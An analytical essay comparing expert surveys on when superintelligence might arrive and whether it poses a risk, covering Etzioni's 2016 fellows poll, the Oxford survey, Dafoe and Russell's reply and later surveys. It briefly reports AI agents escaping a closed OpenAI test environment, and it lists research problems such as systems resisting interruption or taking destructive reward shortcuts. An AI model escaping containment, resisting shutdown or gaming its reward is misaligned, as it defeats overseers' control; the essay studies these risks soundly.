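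Two thirds of the replies fell in a category with no upper limit, so they could mean 26 years or a thousand. Earlier pollsters had divided this range. In the 2006 vote at Dartmouth on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 14 participants chose 26 to 50 years and 50 chose more than 50 years, according to results reproduced by Müller and Bostrom. Etzioni's categories would have merged these two groups, which one more option would have kept separate. If he had offered "more than 100 years" and most of the 54 fellows in the open-ended category had chosen it, he would have had much stronger evidence that they saw no need to hurry.

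The answer "never" is also ambiguous. A fellow might have chosen it because they thought that superintelligence was impossible, that people would decide not to build it, or that civilisation would collapse first. Only the first reason is scepticism about the technology, and the last is not reassuring.

Etzioni himself interpreted "more than 25 years" as "beyond the foreseeable horizon." He could defend this by saying that nobody can forecast a technology that far ahead, so work on its dangers would mostly be guesswork. That position is reasonable, and some of what Conitzer said about long forecasts supports it. But if forecasts that far ahead are impossible, nobody can predict that the technology will be safe either. When to begin safety work also depends on how long it would take, which none of the fellows had a chance to estimate.

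### The first ten years

None of the 80 respondents expected superintelligence within the period covered by the first answer, which ended in March 2026, and it had not arrived by then.

AI agents could already do useful office work by early 2026, when Etzioni discussed them at an event covered in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes and the messy reality of the AI boom*. An agent built by Vercept, a company he had co-founded, could read a user's screen, find the right buttons and carry out a task. But Etzioni said an agent might save an hour and a half of work on one request and then produce garbage on a nearly identical one. An agent with that failing doesn't meet the poll's definition of superintelligence, which is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

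AI has improved greatly since then. By the end of November 2026 it had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades, so the claim that machines lack anything like scientific creativity is no longer plausible. In mathematics, at least, AI can now outdo the best mathematicians on some of the problems they care about most.

It still doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to be far ahead in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Brilliance at mathematics doesn't make up for poor judgement elsewhere. Even people who think superintelligence is close speak of it as something still to come. In September 2026, CBS News covered one such warning in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) featured experts who thought superintelligence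 might arrive as soon as the following year because AI was speeding up research and might create a runaway loop.

The fellows don't deserve much credit for the first ten years, because hardly anyone in the dispute had predicted superintelligence by 2026. Neither Bostrom nor Russell had. The second period, from March 2026 to March 2041, is the harder test. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, as the experts in Croxton's article predict, only six of the 80 respondents will have chosen the correct answer, and it will have come 14 years before the end of what Etzioni called the foreseeable horizon. If it hasn't arrived by 2041, the other 74 will have been right that it wouldn't come within 25 years, but the 20 of them who answered "never" could still be proved wrong later.

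Some of the people building AI now treat superintelligence as a practical matter. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step. They may be wrong about how soon such limits will matter, but in 2016 a proposal like this would have sounded like science fiction to many of the fellows.

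### Hinton and Etzioni since the poll

Hinton's answer to the poll isn't public. When he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. If he held that earlier view in March 2016, the natural choice would have been "more than 25 years". Later in May 2023, he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

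By then, both his forecast and his level of concern had changed. The two are logically separate, but a danger that seems 40 years away is easier to leave to other people. His case also shows how quickly an expert's forecast can go out of date, because he was one of the poll's most distinguished respondents and about seven years later he had abandoned the sort of timeline given in its most popular answer.

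Etzioni's views have changed much less. In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, he proposed that people watch for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was coming, such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that could formulate their own learning problems. He thought there would be ample time to design off switches once these signs began to appear. That depends on a long gap between the first signs and human-level AI. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the gap could be short.

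At the event in early 2026, he rejected a claim by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that people were witnessing the birth of a new digital species. "These are still tools," he said, according to GeekWire. "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf." He did worry about how people might use them, for example by having thousands of agents flood local elections with fake media. He also called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a "security nightmare", because agents with access to their users' private information were reading posts that nobody controlled.

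By the autumn Etzioni was debating the risks with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. A few months earlier, AI agents had escaped from a closed OpenAI test environment. Etzioni (2026) recounted in *Etzioni on AI* that the two men disagreed over whether this was rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves, and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

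## The reply by Dafoe and Russell, and whether the surveys conflict

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review on 2 November 2016, six weeks after his article. Dafoe, an assistant professor at Yale, was helping to run a new survey of machine-learning researchers that year, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Russell was one of the 80 fellows who had replied to Etzioni's poll, and he complained that Etzioni had "completely misconstrued" his answer. He had also left a comment on the Oxford survey, so he apparently took part in both.

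Dafoe and Russell's article was titled "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". AI Impacts cites it with "the Experts Are" in place of "We Are", which is a much bigger claim because it needs survey evidence, whereas the two professors could report their own worry without any data. The article's arguments about the risk hold up better than some of its arguments about what experts believed.

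### A question about dates

The subtitle of Etzioni's article attributed its claim about a threat to "the people who should really know". Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he had asked these people only about dates, not about a threat. They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked some of the most cited people in the field about harm. Both points were correct, and Etzioni didn't dispute either in his published response.

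Expecting superintelligence to arrive late doesn't imply a lack of concern about it. Russell himself chose "more than 25 years" and thought the danger was serious. Bostrom would presumably have chosen the same option, since he wrote that the medians in his own surveys "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". So two of the people most closely associated with the worry belonged with the 92.5% whom the headline presented as unworried. However, this doesn't show how many of the other 53 fellows who chose "more than 25 years" shared Russell's concern.

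Dafoe and Russell were a little unfair to the body of Etzioni's article. They accused him of setting a "trap" by declaring 25 years to be beyond the foreseeable horizon and then deducing that neither Russell nor Bostrom saw a threat. In the body, he concluded only that the data didn't support predictions of superintelligence within that horizon. The claim about a threat was in the headline and subtitle, which editors often write, but Etzioni didn't disown them in his response.

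Dafoe and Russell also thought Etzioni had attacked the wrong part of Bostrom's case. His complaint about Bostrom's use of opinion surveys implied that the book depended on them, but Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was close. Bostrom's central argument is about what a superintelligence might do if people specified its goals badly, and it applies equally whether the machine is built in 2040 or 2140.

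Dates matter slightly more than this suggests. Dafoe and Russell credited Bostrom's book with explaining why superintelligence could be so harmful and why people should start work "well in advance". The second point depends on timing. If researchers knew that superintelligence was 500 years away, hardly anyone would want to start in 2016. Bostrom's argument for starting early requires a decent chance that it arrives within a century or so, which is a far weaker assumption than that it is imminent. The fellow who told Etzioni "Centuries most likely", in a comment BioEdge quoted, was disputing even the weaker assumption. The poll put that fellow in the same category as Russell, so it can't show how common either view was.

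### Can a distant danger wait?

Dafoe and Russell also rejected the idea that people can ignore a possible catastrophe if most experts expect it to be decades away. They wrote that this reasoning would also mean nobody should worry about climate change. Muehlhauser had made the same comparison in his 2014 article for the World Economic Forum.

The comparison answers anyone who thinks that distance alone is a reason for inaction, but it is a weaker reply to Etzioni, who wrote that superintelligence lay beyond the *foreseeable* horizon. Climate scientists can project warming many decades ahead because they understand how greenhouse gases trap heat and can check their models against measurements. Nobody had anything similar for superintelligence in 2016. Carbon dioxide emitted today also adds to later warming, so delay clearly makes the problem worse. The harm from delaying AI safety research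 is harder to see and depends on how long the research would take.

Russell offered a better analogy in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He imagined astronomers discovering a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a way to stop it, because nobody could know in advance how long that would take. The right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as when the danger arrives. He also revised Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Since companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI more capable, he thought the situation was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

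The asteroid analogy also has a weakness, because the astronomers know that the asteroid is coming, while the sceptics doubted that any such threat existed. But the argument holds even when the threat is far from certain. Someone who gave the TOP100's median answers in the Oxford survey would have put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2024 and 50% by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, it reaches about 28% by 2036. If this person also thought that making HLMI safe would take twenty years of research, work begun in 2016 would have about a 28% chance of finishing too late. The same person could still have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

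Barack Obama, then the US president, took a more relaxed view in an interview with Wired that autumn. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as saying that it was prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If it took three or five decades to arrive, he thought, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". Waiting for benchmarks is sensible if they appear long before the machines do, but it could leave too little time if the last steps are quick or if the safety problem is harder than building the machine. Neither the Oxford survey nor the fellows poll had a question about how much warning people would get.

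A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that anyone had useful work to do in 2016. Bostrom tried to answer that doubt when the White House asked for public comments on AI that summer. MIRI reprinted part of his submission, in which he listed four "shovel ready" research topics:

- keeping a learning system's behaviour on track when people can rarely check it
- making sure that it has no incentive to resist interruption
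- stopping it from finding destructive shortcuts to its reward
- working out what people want from their behaviour, even though people aren't perfectly rational.

These are technical problems that researchers can study in ordinary software. Alex Kozak of X, Google's former research lab for ambitious projects, told the White House that a paper on some of the same problems had identified the right challenges for building better and safer products. So at least some of the work was useful even if superintelligence never arrived, which weakens the objection that it was too early to begin.

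### Do warnings deny the benefits?

Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI. Dafoe and Russell called this argument "nonsense" and compared it to accusing engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting that nuclear power stations produce cheap electricity. They added that it didn't even apply to Bostrom, who expected that people who managed to control AI could go on to make "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment".

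Russell added in 2019 that if AI had no potential benefits, nobody would be trying to build it and there would be no danger to discuss. He also argued that people won't get the benefits if they don't deal with the risks, and gave nuclear power as an example. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry added capacity between 1991 and 2010 at about a tenth of its earlier rate.

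This answers the charge that worried people deny the benefits, but Etzioni's more serious concern was that unjustified fear could delay useful technology and lead to deaths. The nuclear example doesn't resolve that concern. Russell blamed the accidents for the industry's decline, but a critic could blame the public's reaction to them and conclude that alarm about AI might do similar damage. Whether warnings do more good than harm depends on how likely the danger is and how people respond to the warnings. Dafoe and Russell discussed neither at length.

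### More than half of the TOP100

Dafoe and Russell cited the Oxford survey's TOP100 group as evidence that experts did see a threat. They wrote that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance, which Dafoe and Russell called "substantial", that human-level AI would be bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity. The group had 29 respondents, so "more than half" means at least 15 people if all of them answered the question.

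The paper's tables can't confirm this. Müller and Bostrom gave only averages for the question about harm, and for the TOP100 the two bad outcomes together averaged 21%. That average is possible if all 29 respondents gave a figure of 15% or more, but also if only three did, provided that those three thought a bad outcome very likely and the other 26 all said 14%. The raw answers would show how many did. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put them on the survey's website, which has a page for the poll, PT-AI's *Questionnaire Results*.

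The claim that more than half of the 29 answers were at least 15% means that the median was at least 15%. If it is correct, the middle respondent saw an appreciable chance of harm, and the 21% average wasn't due only to a few pessimists.

Still, Dafoe and Russell overstated the evidence by using the figure under a headline about existential risk. Of the 21 percentage points, 13 were for "on balance bad" and only 8 for existential catastrophe. Their majority would include someone who put 15% on HLMI being somewhat bad for humanity and zero on catastrophe. They also didn't explain why they chose 15% as the threshold. They would presumably have used a higher one if more than half of the respondents had reached it, so the median was probably not far above 15%.

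They also left out the response rate, saying that Bostrom "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers" without mentioning that 71 of them didn't reply. If exactly 15 of the 29 respondents (52%) gave at least a 15% chance of harm, the number among all 100 could be anywhere from 15 to 86. For a majority of the 100 to hold this view, at least 36 of the 71 nonrespondents (51%) would have to share it. So there would be no majority if unworried researchers were even slightly less likely to reply.

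Etzioni's finding about dates is much more reliable than the TOP100 figure, because only a huge difference between the fellows who replied and those who didn't could overturn it. But of the two, only the TOP100 figure bears on danger. Even its lower limit, 15 of the hundred most cited authors in AI, counts against the claim that hardly any serious researcher saw much chance of harm.

### "Inevitable"

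Dafoe and Russell also wrote that Etzioni could "just as easily" have chosen the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They got the 75% by adding the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years" to the six who answered "10–25 years", which makes 60 of the 80.

None of these 60 people said that superintelligence was inevitable. The only alternative to choosing a date was "never", so a fellow who thought it 60% likely to arrive eventually would have had as good a reason to choose a date as one who was certain. Their answers therefore don't show how many of them thought it inevitable. The "experts" in the imagined headline were also only the fellows who replied. Among all 193 fellows, the share who expected superintelligence eventually could be anywhere from 31% to 90%.

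Dafoe and Russell probably meant the line partly as a joke. "Just as easily" suggests that they thought their headline was no better supported than Etzioni's, and they offered it to show how easily the same answers could be presented as the opposite message. As a serious summary, their headline overstates what the poll found, though less than Etzioni's does. The fellows indirectly answered whether superintelligence would come, by choosing between a date and "never", but they were not asked about danger. A fair headline would have been that three quarters of those who replied expected superintelligence eventually, and most of them not within 25 years.

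### Would the Oxford respondents have said "more than 25 years"?

Dafoe and Russell wrote that their "detailed analysis" showed Etzioni's results to be "entirely consistent" with the ones Bostrom cited. They gave only a short version in the article, noting that more than half of Bostrom's respondents had put even a 50% chance of merely human-level intelligence more than 25 years away.

This is true of the whole Oxford sample if the 25 years start with the survey in 2012 and 2013, because they then end in 2037 or 2038, before the median date of 2040. If they start with Etzioni's poll, they end in March 2041, and the published median doesn't show whether more than half of the dates were later than that. The claim holds for the TOP100 either way, since that group's median was 2050.

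Suppose a researcher gave the TOP100's published median answer to every question and then received Etzioni's poll in March 2016. She gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so she gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, 25 years after the poll. She also gave superintelligence a 50% chance of following within thirty years of HLMI. Any HLMI built between the Oxford survey and 2041 would have less than thirty years to lead to superintelligence by 2041. If her estimate of the gap between the two did not depend on when HLMI arrived, the chance of superintelligence following in time was below half, and her overall chance of superintelligence by 2041 was under 25%. "More than 25 years" was clearly a better answer for her than either of the earlier options.

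The more precise estimates in the table are based on further assumptions. Each group's median respondent is assumed to have seen no chance of HLMI at the beginning of 2014, with the chance then rising evenly between the dates given. The upper limit is the chance of HLMI by 2041 multiplied by the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. The last column also accounts for the shorter time left for superintelligence to follow if HLMI arrives late, using the group's answers about superintelligence within two years and within thirty years of HLMI.

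| Group | Chance of HLMI by 2041 | Upper limit for superintelligence by 2041 | Rough estimate for superintelligence by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100 | 36% | 18% | 8% |
| EETN | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| PT-AI | 39% | 23% | 11% |
| AGI | 52% | 46% | 22% |
| All | 51% | 38% | 17% |

These are calculations about imaginary people, because the person with a group's median answer to one question needn't have the median answer to the next. They are also probably a bit high, because Etzioni's poll set a stricter standard for superintelligence than the Oxford form did. (It is tempting to notice that the 8% for the TOP100 almost matches the 7.5% of fellows who expected superintelligence within 25 years, but that is a coincidence. One is a probability that a single person might hold, and the other is a share of people.)

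In every row, the probability that superintelligence arrives by 2041 is below 50%, which supports Dafoe and Russell on dates. People with the views recorded in the Oxford survey would mostly have answered "more than 25 years" or "never", as a large majority of Etzioni's respondents did, so Etzioni hadn't refuted Bostrom's data.

But this consistency does little to confirm any particular view, because the table shows that Etzioni's result fits very different ones. Even the AGI group, enthusiasts who thought superintelligence would almost certainly follow HLMI within thirty years, comes out at less than even odds of superintelligence within 25 years. Typical members of that group and of the TOP100 would both have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. He had set out to show that senior researchers were more cautious than Bostrom's respondents, but his answer options put cautious and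 enthusiastic researchers in the same category.

### The fellows who said "never"

The 25% of fellows who answered "never" are harder to reconcile with the Oxford survey. Dafoe and Russell explained why so many people had chosen "more than 25 years" but did not discuss the "never" group, and their article cites only the other 75%.

In the Oxford survey, 4.1% of respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. The comparison with the fellows depends heavily on which figure one uses. If these had been random samples of 170 and 80 people, the gap between 16.5% and the fellows' 25% could easily have arisen by chance, but the gap between 4.1% and 25% almost certainly couldn't. Neither was a random sample, so this is only a rough guide to which differences are worth explaining.

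Walsh thought it was difficult to compare the two surveys. The only match he offered was between Etzioni's question about superintelligence and the Oxford question about a 90% chance of HLMI. If the two questions are equated, he wrote, the answers look similar. This works because two differences roughly cancel out. HLMI is an easier milestone than superintelligence and should come earlier, but people give a later date for a 90% chance of something than for a 50% chance.

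There is no good reason to think the fellows read the question that way. Someone asked when something will happen usually gives a best guess, which is closer to the 50% date. If the fellows' answers are compared with those to the 50% question, the surveys still agree on dates, as the table shows, but the fellows seem far more inclined to say "never".

Some of this gap arises because Etzioni's poll asked about superintelligence, while the "never" option in the Oxford survey applied to HLMI. A respondent to the Oxford survey could be confident that HLMI would arrive and still doubt that anything much smarter would follow. The median TOP100 respondent gave at least a 90% chance of HLMI eventually and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it, which together imply only that superintelligence has at least a 45% chance of ever arriving. That respondent would need to add about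 five percentage points for a slower transition before "eventually" became more likely than "never". Most people who gave a thirty-year transition a 50% chance would probably add at least that much, but someone slightly more sceptical could reasonably have answered "never" in Etzioni's poll without having answered "never" about HLMI in the Oxford survey.

The makeup of the samples may explain some of the remaining difference. The Oxford figures for "never" cover all 170 respondents, 72 of whom had attended a conference on building general intelligence and were unlikely to think it impossible. The paper doesn't give separate "never" figures for the TOP100. Their share could be anywhere from zero to 24%, depending on how many of the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% date belonged to that group. The fellows' share was 25%, so the published tables can't show whether the most cited authors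 and the fellows really disagreed.

Another possibility is that the fellows were more doubtful. Some senior researchers expressed similar doubts in public that year. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by a Stanford-based panel that included Etzioni, came out in September 2016 and stated that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell wrote in 2019 that, to his knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He found the claim as odd as leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what felt like an attack.

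The 20 fellows who answered "never" did so anonymously six months before that report, when they had less reason to display loyalty to the field. Some may have answered that way because they were irritated with Bostrom or believed people would choose not to build superintelligence. But a fair number of eminent researchers probably had sincere doubts that superintelligence was possible, and Dafoe and Russell's phrase "entirely consistent" hides this.

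### Etzioni's response

MIT Technology Review printed a short response from Etzioni beneath the article. He said he was delighted to find that he agreed with Dafoe and Russell on three critical matters.

The first was that people should refrain from personal attacks. Dafoe and Russell had accused Etzioni's article of an ad hominem attack, and he apologised for quoting the anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he hadn't meant to endorse the comparison, and that Bostrom had already accepted his apology by email.

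Etzioni also said that they all wanted to use data to assess claims about the risk of AI, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". The agreement was limited. His poll did have new data about dates, but Dafoe and Russell's main complaint was that it had none on risk, and Etzioni repeated his claim without addressing this.

The third point was that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. Both sides said this, but they had different errors in mind. Dafoe and Russell objected to stories about a machine spontaneously becoming conscious and malevolent. They thought the real danger was that deploying a system more intelligent than the people who had specified its objectives might have unpredictable and irreversible results. Etzioni worried that the coverage had made people too afraid, but correcting the error Dafoe and Russell described could make readers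 more afraid.

He added that a White House report had eased this concern "to some extent". He acknowledged that they still differed on many details and ended by saying that "time will tell".

### What the White House report said

The report was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016). The council coordinates science policy across the US government, and its Committee on Technology approved the text. In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broad intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans in the next 20 years.

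The report defines "General AI" as a system at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than HLMI in most respects. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. "Consensus" was too strong a word, because a footnote to that sentence gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only 14 years off, to centuries away.

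The committee's conclusion that best supports Etzioni is that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. These included addressing existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". The committee added that prudence called for some attention to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but said this shouldn't be the main driver of policy.

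Dafoe and Russell could have accepted most of that. MIRI, which had campaigned for years for more attention to superintelligence, called the report "very promising" and highlighted its recommendation on long-term research. Etzioni could cite the same passage because it also advised the government against reorganising its policies around the danger. The two sides disagreed less about near-term public policy than their headlines suggested.

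It is also odd that Etzioni relied on the report, because it uses the survey he had criticised. In a section on monitoring progress, the committee recommended polling experts repeatedly, citing Müller and Bostrom's survey as an example. It reported that 80% of respondents believed human-level General AI would eventually be achieved, and that half thought it at least 50% likely by 2040. The second figure matches the survey's overall median, although the survey asked about HLMI rather than human-level General AI. The 80% figure isn't in the published tables. The nearest is the 83.5% who did not tick "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely. If that was the source, the committee misread it, because someone who thinks the chance of HLMI will never reach 90% may still expect it to arrive.

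The committee didn't explain how this survey fits with the claim in the covering letter. If the chance of HLMI rises evenly between the dates given, the median answers imply a chance by 2036 of about 41% for the whole Oxford sample and about 28% for the TOP100, neither of which is "very unlikely". The higher bar for General AI accounts for some of the difference, and the committee did call the survey's predictions highly uncertain. It noted elsewhere that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than coin tosses, which is a reason to distrust its own 20-year forecast too.

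The committee had also received submissions from professional societies, some of which made claims about what most researchers thought, and MIRI reprinted extracts. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, told the White House that most AI researchers were "skeptical about the prospects" of superintelligent AI as Bostrom had described it. AAAI had sent out Etzioni's poll a few months earlier, and 75% of the fellows who replied had expected superintelligence eventually, so Smith's claim is accurate only if he meant prospects in the near future. Yet he also called for urgent research to make AI safer and for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Sven Koenig, writing for another society's AI group, was closer to the poll results when he said most experts agreed that such systems were decades away and might never exist.

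Etzioni may have hoped the report would lead to calmer press coverage, but the early signs were mixed. Within days of the report's release, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* introduced an interview with him by saying that the White House was helping to prepare the country "for a future when machines can think like humans". The committee had said that this possibility should have little effect on policy.

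The 20-year period in the covering letter ends in October 2036. AI has improved so much in the first half of it that Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely" already looks overconfident.

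## Larger surveys of AI researchers from 2016 on

In 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, worked with Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans on a bigger survey. AI Impacts dates its page on the survey to June 2016, three months before Etzioni's article. But the team didn't release the results until May 2017, so they played no part in the MIT Technology Review exchange, in which Etzioni argued with Dafoe and Russell about the older surveys.

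The team asked the same people about timing, harm and research priorities, which neither earlier survey had done. They also tested how much wording mattered by giving different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups, and found that it greatly affected the answers.

### A mainstream sample and a higher bar

The team contacted 1,634 authors who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (22%) replied. That is a lower response rate than Etzioni got from the fellows or Müller and Bostrom got from the TOP100, so the worst-case bounds are wider. But the team didn't recruit anybody through a conference on thinking machines, which was the main weakness of the Oxford sample. Slate Star Codex called the result "a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field". (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend,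 so he wasn't a neutral judge.)

The new survey defined HLMI much more strictly than the Oxford survey had. HLMI would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. A machine that matched typical lawyers, teachers and accountants but couldn't fix a sink might count as HLMI under the Oxford definition but clearly not under this one. Grace said the team changed the definition partly because they feared people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

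### What machine-learning authors said about danger

The team reused the Oxford survey's question about harm, with its five outcomes, but gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome and "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad one. The median respondent gave the extremely bad outcome a 5% chance.

Alexander thought the answers looked much like those of the TOP100, the most cited authors in the Oxford survey, who gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%. But the 5% from the 2016 survey is a median. In later rounds of that survey, the median stayed at 5%, while the mean was 14% in one year and 9% in another. If the 2016 answers were spread similarly, the machine-learning authors' mean was at least as high as the TOP100's.

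The team also gave some respondents a summary of Russell's argument about machines that do what people ask for rather than what people want. Of those who answered, about 70% considered this at least a moderately important problem. That includes 31% who called it moderately important, 34% who called it important and 5% who put it among the most important problems in the field. Another 19% said it wasn't an important problem, and 11% said it wasn't a real one.

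Far fewer, about 8%, thought it more valuable to work on this problem at the time than on other problems in AI, while 28% thought it equally valuable and 63% less valuable. AI Impacts emphasised that a third of respondents considered it *at least* as valuable as other problems, which is true but sounds much more enthusiastic than the answers were.

Alexander found it odd that people would agree machines might end up with goals hostile to humanity but rank the problem below others. He suspected that some researchers had accepted the argument without letting it affect their priorities, as people do with arguments for giving money to the poor. A more charitable explanation is that many thought the problem was real but too early to work on, as Ng did. Respondents could also call the problem moderately important without believing that it might wipe out humanity, because a system that follows its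 instructions exactly causes many smaller accidents.

On safety research in general, 47% of respondents wanted society to give it more priority, 41% wanted no change and 11% wanted less. (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, later gave the 2016 figure for those wanting more as 49%.) Respondents who wanted more priority outnumbered those who wanted less by about four to one, which doesn't fit the headline on Etzioni's article very well, but the answers don't show widespread alarm among researchers either.

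These researchers' estimates of how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI were similar to the TOP100's. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty years. The TOP100's figures were 5% and 50%. This is further evidence that the Oxford survey's pooled figure of 75% within thirty years was mostly due to the enthusiasts it surveyed at AGI conferences.

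The sceptics also had some support. The team asked what people most often misunderstood when they worried about future AI, and 74 respondents described a misunderstanding. The most common, given by 13 of them, was underestimating how far away artificial general intelligence was at the current rate of progress. Only two said people overestimated the distance.

### How much the wording moved the dates

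The team randomly gave each respondent one of two formats for questions about timing. Half gave the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the halves should mostly reflect the format rather than the people. The table shows the median answers for four of the events.

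| Event | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |
| Machines can do a surgeon's job | 10, 30, 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Machines can do an AI researcher's job | 25, 50, 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 50, 90, 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |

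Respondents who named dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. If the format made no difference, the other half should have given HLMI about a 50% chance within 40 years, but their median was only 30%. (The team had meant to ask about 50 years and typed 40 by mistake, which luckily made the comparison exact.)

Asking about jobs had an even bigger effect. Instead of answering the HLMI question, some respondents considered four particular jobs, and then an existing job they thought would be among the last that machines could do, before estimating when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance of happening within 90 years, compared with 40 years for HLMI. In the other format, the median chance within twenty years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for every occupation.

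These answers contradict each other. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can also do every job, including AI research, so HLMI can't arrive before machines are able to do all jobs. Yet respondents expected HLMI ten years before machines could do AI research. Alexander suggested that researchers put their own job so late because they know in detail how hard it is, while other work, such as writing a best-seller, looks simple from a distance. A similar effect may explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs. "Every task" is abstract, and someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work is more likely to think of what machines can't do.

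Grace and colleagues later pointed out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question on occupations followed questions about particular jobs. They didn't know what caused the gap, but it wasn't a fluke, since it has appeared in every round of the survey.

### What this means for the Oxford survey and the fellows poll

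Müller and Bostrom had asked for dates at fixed probabilities, the format that produced earlier predicted dates in 2016. Their medians were therefore probably towards the early end of the range the same people might have given. If the effect on the TOP100 was similar, respondents who gave 2050 as the date for a 50% chance of HLMI might have given only about a 30% chance if asked how likely HLMI was by 2050.

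Etzioni's poll was more like the other format, because the fellows had to consider whether superintelligence would arrive within periods he had chosen. This difference alone may explain some of the apparent contrast between the cautious fellows and the bullish Oxford respondents.

Etzioni's finding that few fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years still holds. In 2016, respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within twenty years at 10%. The answers of those who gave dates imply about 18%, if the probability rises evenly between the dates they gave for a 10% and a 50% chance. Both figures are far below 50%, and superintelligence is a harder milestone than HLMI. These experiments don't support his other inference, that a danger so far away needed no attention.

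The exact years are unreliable, because a change in the question could move the answer by fifty years. Writers on both sides had treated 2040 and 2050 as what experts believed. Comparisons between groups in the same survey are safer, since everyone answered the same question. The Oxford survey's AGI group did seem to expect HLMI earlier than its group of most cited authors did.

Even among mainstream researchers, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years on average, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. More than half of respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, so many of them must have been wrong about their colleagues. This is a reason to doubt what researchers told reporters about the views of "most people in the field", even when they were sincere.

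The 2016 experiments all concerned dates. The team used only one version of the harm question that year, so the results don't show whether the Oxford figures on harm were equally sensitive to wording.

### Walsh's test of the Oxford sample

In early 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 AI experts using the Oxford definition of HLMI. They gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, 21 years later than the pooled Oxford date. This supports Etzioni's suspicion about the Oxford sample, at least on timing.

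The size of the gap is less certain than it looks, because Walsh was mainly studying jobs. His respondents first reviewed 70 occupations, ten at a time, and marked those they thought machines might take over within two decades. The AI experts marked 31 on average. Respondents then estimated when HLMI would arrive. In the 2016 survey, people who had just considered a handful of jobs gave much later dates, so Walsh's long list may have had the same effect.

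It can't explain why his experts were more cautious than the public. The website readers he also surveyed filled in the same form and marked more jobs (36.5 on average), yet they expected HLMI about two decades sooner. But it could explain part of the gap between his experts' forecasts and those of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

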